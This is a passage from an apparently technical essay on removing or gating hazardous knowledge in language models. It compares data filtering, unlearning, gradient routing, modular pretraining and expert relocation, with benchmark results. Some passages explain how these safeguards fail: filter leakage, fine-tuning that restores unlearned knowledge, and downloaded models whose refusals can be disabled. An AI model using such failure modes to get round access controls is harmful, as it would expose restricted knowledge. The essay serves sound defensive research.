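The team points out that a person who can search for a document could read it without the model's help. This is a fair reply if the person can understand the document unaided, but less fair if they need a model to interpret or combine several documents.

A monitor is therefore needed again, and how good it can be depends on where the text comes from. If the restricted material is in the provider's own database, ordinary access control can protect it. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this for closed models, pairing a model trained on filtered data with a database of the missing knowledge that only trusted users can access. If the text comes from the open web or from the user, the provider does not control the source, so a monitor has to judge the prompt or the answer.

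### Knowledge that the model works out

A capable model might reconstruct what the developer removed. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again at very large scales, because a very large model may learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slipped through the filter or that a search tool supplied. The protein study is mild evidence against this, since its models needed data from a viral family to do well on that family and did not easily generalise from others. No published experiment has settled the question for frontier models, which can reason for far longer than any model in these studies.

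This is the hardest case for a monitor, which can check only the text the model produces. Rathi and Radford see one advantage, because a model has to write out a lot of reasoning to derive something it was never taught, which gives an outside classifier more to examine.

### Documents that the filter misses

Filters also make mistakes. The output of Rathi and Radford's best token classifier differed from their reference labels 11% of the time, and deliberately adding even a small number of errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline material. This also removes some useful knowledge, though a large enough model can recover much of it from the remaining text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering very large datasets is expensive and can lower their quality.

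Deciding what to remove can itself be difficult. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) note that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song is unlikely to know which documents, quotations and near-copies, among trillions of tokens, the model learned the words from. They found that the choice of data determines both what a model can unlearn and what else it gets worse at.

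Filtering has an advantage in verification. A keyword rule is simple enough for anyone to check, and a program can confirm that no training document breaks it. But this proves only that certain words are absent, so a developer still has to test the model to find out whether the knowledge is absent too. A guard on the answers is therefore still useful as a second layer, though it has much less to catch than it would with an unfiltered model.

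### Users who should have the knowledge

Removing knowledge from a model withholds it from every user, so a vetted biologist has no more access to it than a stranger. Filtering and unlearning also tend to damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, which affects students with harmless questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a provider could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The provider would not have to train the complete model from scratch. Most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, so the developer needs fairly little compute to add the missing material back, though they expect that an adversary would still need a lot.

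This arrangement also needs a monitor, but one that is easy to build. The protected object is a whole model on the provider's server, and an access is a request sent to that model. Ordinary code can check the user's account when the request is sent, without judging any text. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so Anthropic has to rely on classifiers instead.

Filtering and unlearning are difficult to use with many restricted topics because each combination of clearances needs its own model. One topic requires two models, and five could require as many as 2⁵ = 32.

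## Storing restricted knowledge in removable parts

Instead of training 32 models, a developer could train one and keep each restricted subject in its own removable block of weights. The provider's server would load the virology block when a vetted biologist sends a request and leave it out for everyone else. Ordinary software could then control access by choosing which blocks to load based on the user's account.

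Storing restricted knowledge in a removable block would give it a marked location and an identifiable moment of access, both of which it lacks in an ordinary model. Getting the knowledge into the block and keeping it out of the rest of the model is difficult, because ordinary training spreads what a model learns across all its weights.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, the gradient from each example can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed blocking some of these changes depending on the training text, so that the developer chooses which weights learn from which material. Their models are now outdated, but most later methods build on the idea.

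The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". In each of the first eight layers, what the model learned from predicting those tokens went into 80 designated neurons. Deleting these neurons after training damaged the whole model, and its loss rose more on ordinary web text than on hazardous biology. A short period of retraining on web text repaired most of the damage. After some retraining on two biology examples, the loss on biology was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 on web text.

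The biology figure barely changed when the team left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the deleted neurons had learned more than the listed words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the designated neurons have learned a subject well, they also help to predict related unlabelled text. This reduces the prediction error on that text, leaving less for the other weights to learn.

### Which weights each example may change

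Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea in December 2025 as selective gradient masking. A toy network with one kept weight, *k*, and one removable weight, *r*, is enough to show its rules:

| Training text | Weights in use | Weights it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as virology | *k* and *r* | *r* only |
| Labelled as general | *k* only, with *r* set to 0 | *k* only |
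| Unlabelled | *k* and *r* | *k* and *r* |

The second rule trains the kept weight to work alone. After training, the developer sets *r* to 0 to remove the virology.

Now suppose the labeller misses one virology document in five, and the missed ones end up among the unlabelled text. Say that the network knows a certain fact once *k* + *r* = 1, and that each document moves every weight it may change by the same small amount. All five documents move *r*, but only the missed one moves *k*, so *r* grows five times as fast. Learning stops at

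*r* = 5/6 and *k* = 1/6

and removing *r* leaves a sixth of the fact behind. A filter with the same labels would discard four documents and train on the fifth as usual. With no removable weight to share the learning, *k* would reach 1 after enough such documents, and the network would know the whole fact.

Shilov and colleagues measured the real effect on a model with 64 million parameters that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, which was 144 million tokens. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

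965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. The 0.7% figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because a model learns far more from its first million tokens of a language than from a later million. But leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging for larger models.

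The team then used selective gradient masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where many articles on other subjects contain some biology. Recovering the lost performance took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 for the unlearning method RMU. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps. Selective gradient masking kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than this strict filter, but needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

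### One module for each subject

Selective gradient masking divides a model into two parts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer, beside a larger core that is always on. The output of this part of the layer is a sum:

output = core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*h*) + …

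where *h* is the input and each *m* is 1 if the user may have that subject and 0 otherwise.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Training on text about a restricted subject always updated that subject's module, and half of the time it also updated the core. For a fifth of the general text, the software switched on a random module so that the core would work about equally well with or without one.

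The core also learns from restricted text, so the separation is a matter of degree. Roland and colleagues measured the effect on a small model trained on children's stories. A score of 0.7 on a topic means the model performed as well as an ordinary model 70% of the way through training. When restricted stories never updated the core, the model scored 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general ones. When they always did, the scores were 0.89 and 0.97. A developer can therefore get a better general model by accepting weaker separation.

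The model still scores 0.69 on a topic it is supposed to lack because predicting a story about aliens mostly takes ordinary English. Models trained on filtered data have similar scores. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened for both methods.

GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With half of the training text unlabelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. Absorption probably explains the difference. The model also maintained its performance on kept subjects with all four modules on, although it had never trained that way. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 sets of permissions from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

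These results come from models that had only been pretrained, and they mostly measure how well the models predict text. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later stages, such as instruction tuning, would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### Millions of removable sources

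A separate module for each item would be hopeless for a provider that wanted to control access to millions of documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, instead let documents share neurons in different combinations. They trained a model with a billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 others. Every article used its own random set of 100 from the pool, so two articles had on average only

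100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25

pool neurons in common. Facts found in a single article tended to settle in that article's neurons, while facts repeated across articles settled in the shared ones.

Switching off an article's set removed most facts that appeared only in that article and preserved those it shared with other articles. Some facts found only in that article survived, but a model retrained without the article also knew them, presumably because it could infer them from related material. This is a good result for a publisher who wants an article withdrawn. It is less reassuring for hazardous knowledge, where it makes little difference whether the model read a procedure or worked it out.

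The developer must also define the sources before training, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle requests that don't match a source. In their tests, they supplied the right article for each question. A public service would need another way to choose which neurons to switch on.

### Moving knowledge that a model already has

All these methods require training from scratch, so they don't help a developer who already has a model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that starts from a finished model. The method, called REX for "relocating into removable experts", works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of three models in the study, has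 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on.

REX begins by finding the experts that hazardous text uses unusually often:

difference for an expert = share of hazardous tokens that use it − share of general tokens that use it

In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the share of hazardous tokens they handle and the share of general tokens, and adds the copies as new, removable experts. An expert that handles 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones handles many tokens of both kinds, so its difference is only 2 points. One that handles 12% and 2% is a better choice, with a difference of 10 points. REX also weakens the eight originals, by half for biology in Qwen3.5, so that they compete less with their copies.

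Training then continues on both kinds of text, with gradients masked so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router, while general text updates only the original experts and the router. The router also cannot send general text to the new experts during this stage, so the original experts must process it without them. Because hazardous text no longer updates the original experts, their hazardous knowledge gradually fades. For biology in Qwen3.5, the team froze the new experts completely, so "relocating" the knowledge meant copying the experts, redirecting the router and letting the knowledge in the originals fade.

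Two penalties steer the router. The first depends on *z*, the share of the selected experts' total weight that goes to the new ones. For biology in Qwen3.5, it is

6 × max(0, 0.75 − *z*) on hazardous text, and max(0, *z* − 0.02) on general text

If the new experts get 60% of the weight on hazardous text, the penalty is 6 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.9, and it disappears at 75%. The second penalty applies to general text and pushes the new experts' scores below the level at which the router would select them. This matters after training, when the router has to select experts without labels for hazardous and general text. Across the three models, the new experts' share of the weight on hazardous biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text it reached only 35–47%, perhaps because the team had much less of it to train on.

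Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and their router entries, then applies a light round of RMU to clean up the restricted knowledge that remains. RMU scrambles the model's activations on the restricted subject.

### How much knowledge leaves with the experts

The table follows Qwen3.5 through the process for biology, with scores on WMDP's biology questions (WMDP-Bio) and on MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

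| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| After relocation, with the new experts | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts removed, then cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Cleaned model with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 82.4% |

The main result compares the last two REX versions, which have identical weights apart from the new experts. Removing those experts lowers the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by only 2.9. Compared with the original model, the MMLU score falls by 5.2 points, while RMU alone does not lower it.

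Jin and colleagues conclude that the new experts store the hazardous knowledge. The third row suggests that they store only part of it. Before cleanup, removing them lowered the score by just 18.9 points, and the remaining weights still had

(62.9 − 25) / (83.2 − 25) ≈ 65%

of the original model's advantage over the 25% expected from guessing. Some of this knowledge sits in parts that relocation never changes, such as the attention layers. The cleanup then disrupts the remaining experts in three early layers. Putting the new experts back may partly give biology text a way round that disruption, to knowledge that never left the rest of the model. If so, the 48.4 points overstate how much the removable part contains.

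The choice of experts matters, though. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 64.3%, whereas removing the same number of original experts at random, in five separate trials, left it at about 79%. General knowledge was almost the same in both cases.

### What fine-tuning brings back

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned each version of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material taken out.

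| Model that received the fine-tuning | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, reduced version | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, full version, with the new experts removed afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |

RMU lost nearly all its effect, even though the fine-tuning had nothing to do with biology. REX did much better in the last row, apparently because the router sent biology-related text to the new experts during fine-tuning, so removing those experts also removed much of what the model had relearned. The result varied between models, and on Intern-S2 the score after the same procedure was 55.0%.

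The 42.8% applies to a developer who finishes training the full version before releasing the reduced one. Someone who downloads the reduced version doesn't have the removed experts, so the middle row is closer to their situation. The score there is 63.0%, almost exactly what it was before cleanup. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the removal, which is good evidence that removal lasts longer than suppression. It also means the lasting protection is much smaller than the headline figure. The fine-tuning data left out life science, so these scores measure accidental recovery, and someone who deliberately trained the model on biology would probably recover more.

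### Loading as a reference monitor

The software that decides which parts to load comes closer to Anderson's requirements than any system that judges text. On a hosted service, it is tamperproof in the ordinary sense, because a prompt can't add weights to a model. A developer can also publish the model without the removable part and keep that part on its own servers. People who download the model can then disable its refusals, but they still won't have the removable part. This doesn't protect against theft of the full version, which includes the restricted knowledge.

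Complete mediation is also practical, because the server makes one decision before the model starts and applies it to every token of the answer. The design also fails closed, since a module that doesn't load gives the user access to less knowledge, not more. As with LMSM, a server that handles several users in one batch has to keep their permissions separate. But the decision covers only the removable weights. Shilov and colleagues expect that their reduced models, like models trained on filtered data, could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

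The loading code could be short enough to verify, and it has a property much like the confidentiality that researchers proved for seL4. If two copies of a model differ only in the virology module, a user without access to that module gets the same answers from both, given the same random choices, because the server never uses the module for that user.

But this property only restricts access to a block of weights, and the knowledge the provider wants to protect may also be stored elsewhere in the model. Even if the server provably never loads the virology module, the core may have learned some virology during training. Developers can only test for that, which leaves them uncertain about questions they didn't ask. In REX, for example, a perfectly verified loader could withhold the new experts from every unapproved user, and the remaining weights would still answer 62.9% of the questions.

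### The cost of many permission levels

GRAM needs little extra compute to train more permission levels, but the added modules still take up space. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49 million parameters. Twenty modules of that size would more than double the model's size, although each request would use only the modules its sender is allowed to access. Roland and colleagues found that the separation still held with 20 subjects on children's stories, but removed topics leaked somewhat more than with four.

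Testing is harder to scale, because twenty modules allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations and a developer could test only a tiny share of them. Two modules that are harmless separately might together supply something that neither contains, much as two permitted salary averages can reveal a third figure. A provider would probably offer a few standard combinations and test those thoroughly. There is even less evidence about combinations for REX, because Jin and colleagues treated biology and cybersecurity in separate models and did not try to make both removable from one model.

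Modules also divide knowledge by topic, like the domains in Permissioned LLMs, so they are too coarse for a hospital where each doctor is allowed to read a different set of records.

### Dual-use knowledge and ordinary science

Cloud and colleagues warned in 2024 that some capabilities are entangled, meaning they depend on much of the same knowledge. Biology contains much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon, so removing the dangerous part may unavoidably damage the rest. They hoped to reduce this trade-off with routing, but did not expect to eliminate it. Roland and colleagues also accept that clean separation may be impossible with any method.

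With REX, the reduced version of Qwen3.5 scored 66.9% on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, down from 86.9%, while its average on all other subjects fell by less than 3 points. The loss for medical students and nurses is therefore much larger than the overall loss. The reduced version of Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on these subjects, but a version that had only the cleanup scored 85.8%. Jin and colleagues see this as a sign that REX removes knowledge, whereas RMU only suppresses answers to the benchmark. That is plausible, and it suggests that more thorough removal also removes more ordinary science.

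A provider could give medical students the full version, but that would give them the hazardous material too. Smaller modules might help, with one for general virology and another for the dangerous details. That would require labels that separate the two kinds of material within the same paper, and the existing experiments use much coarser labels. GRAM's virology module, for example, learned from whole virology papers, most of which are presumably harmless.
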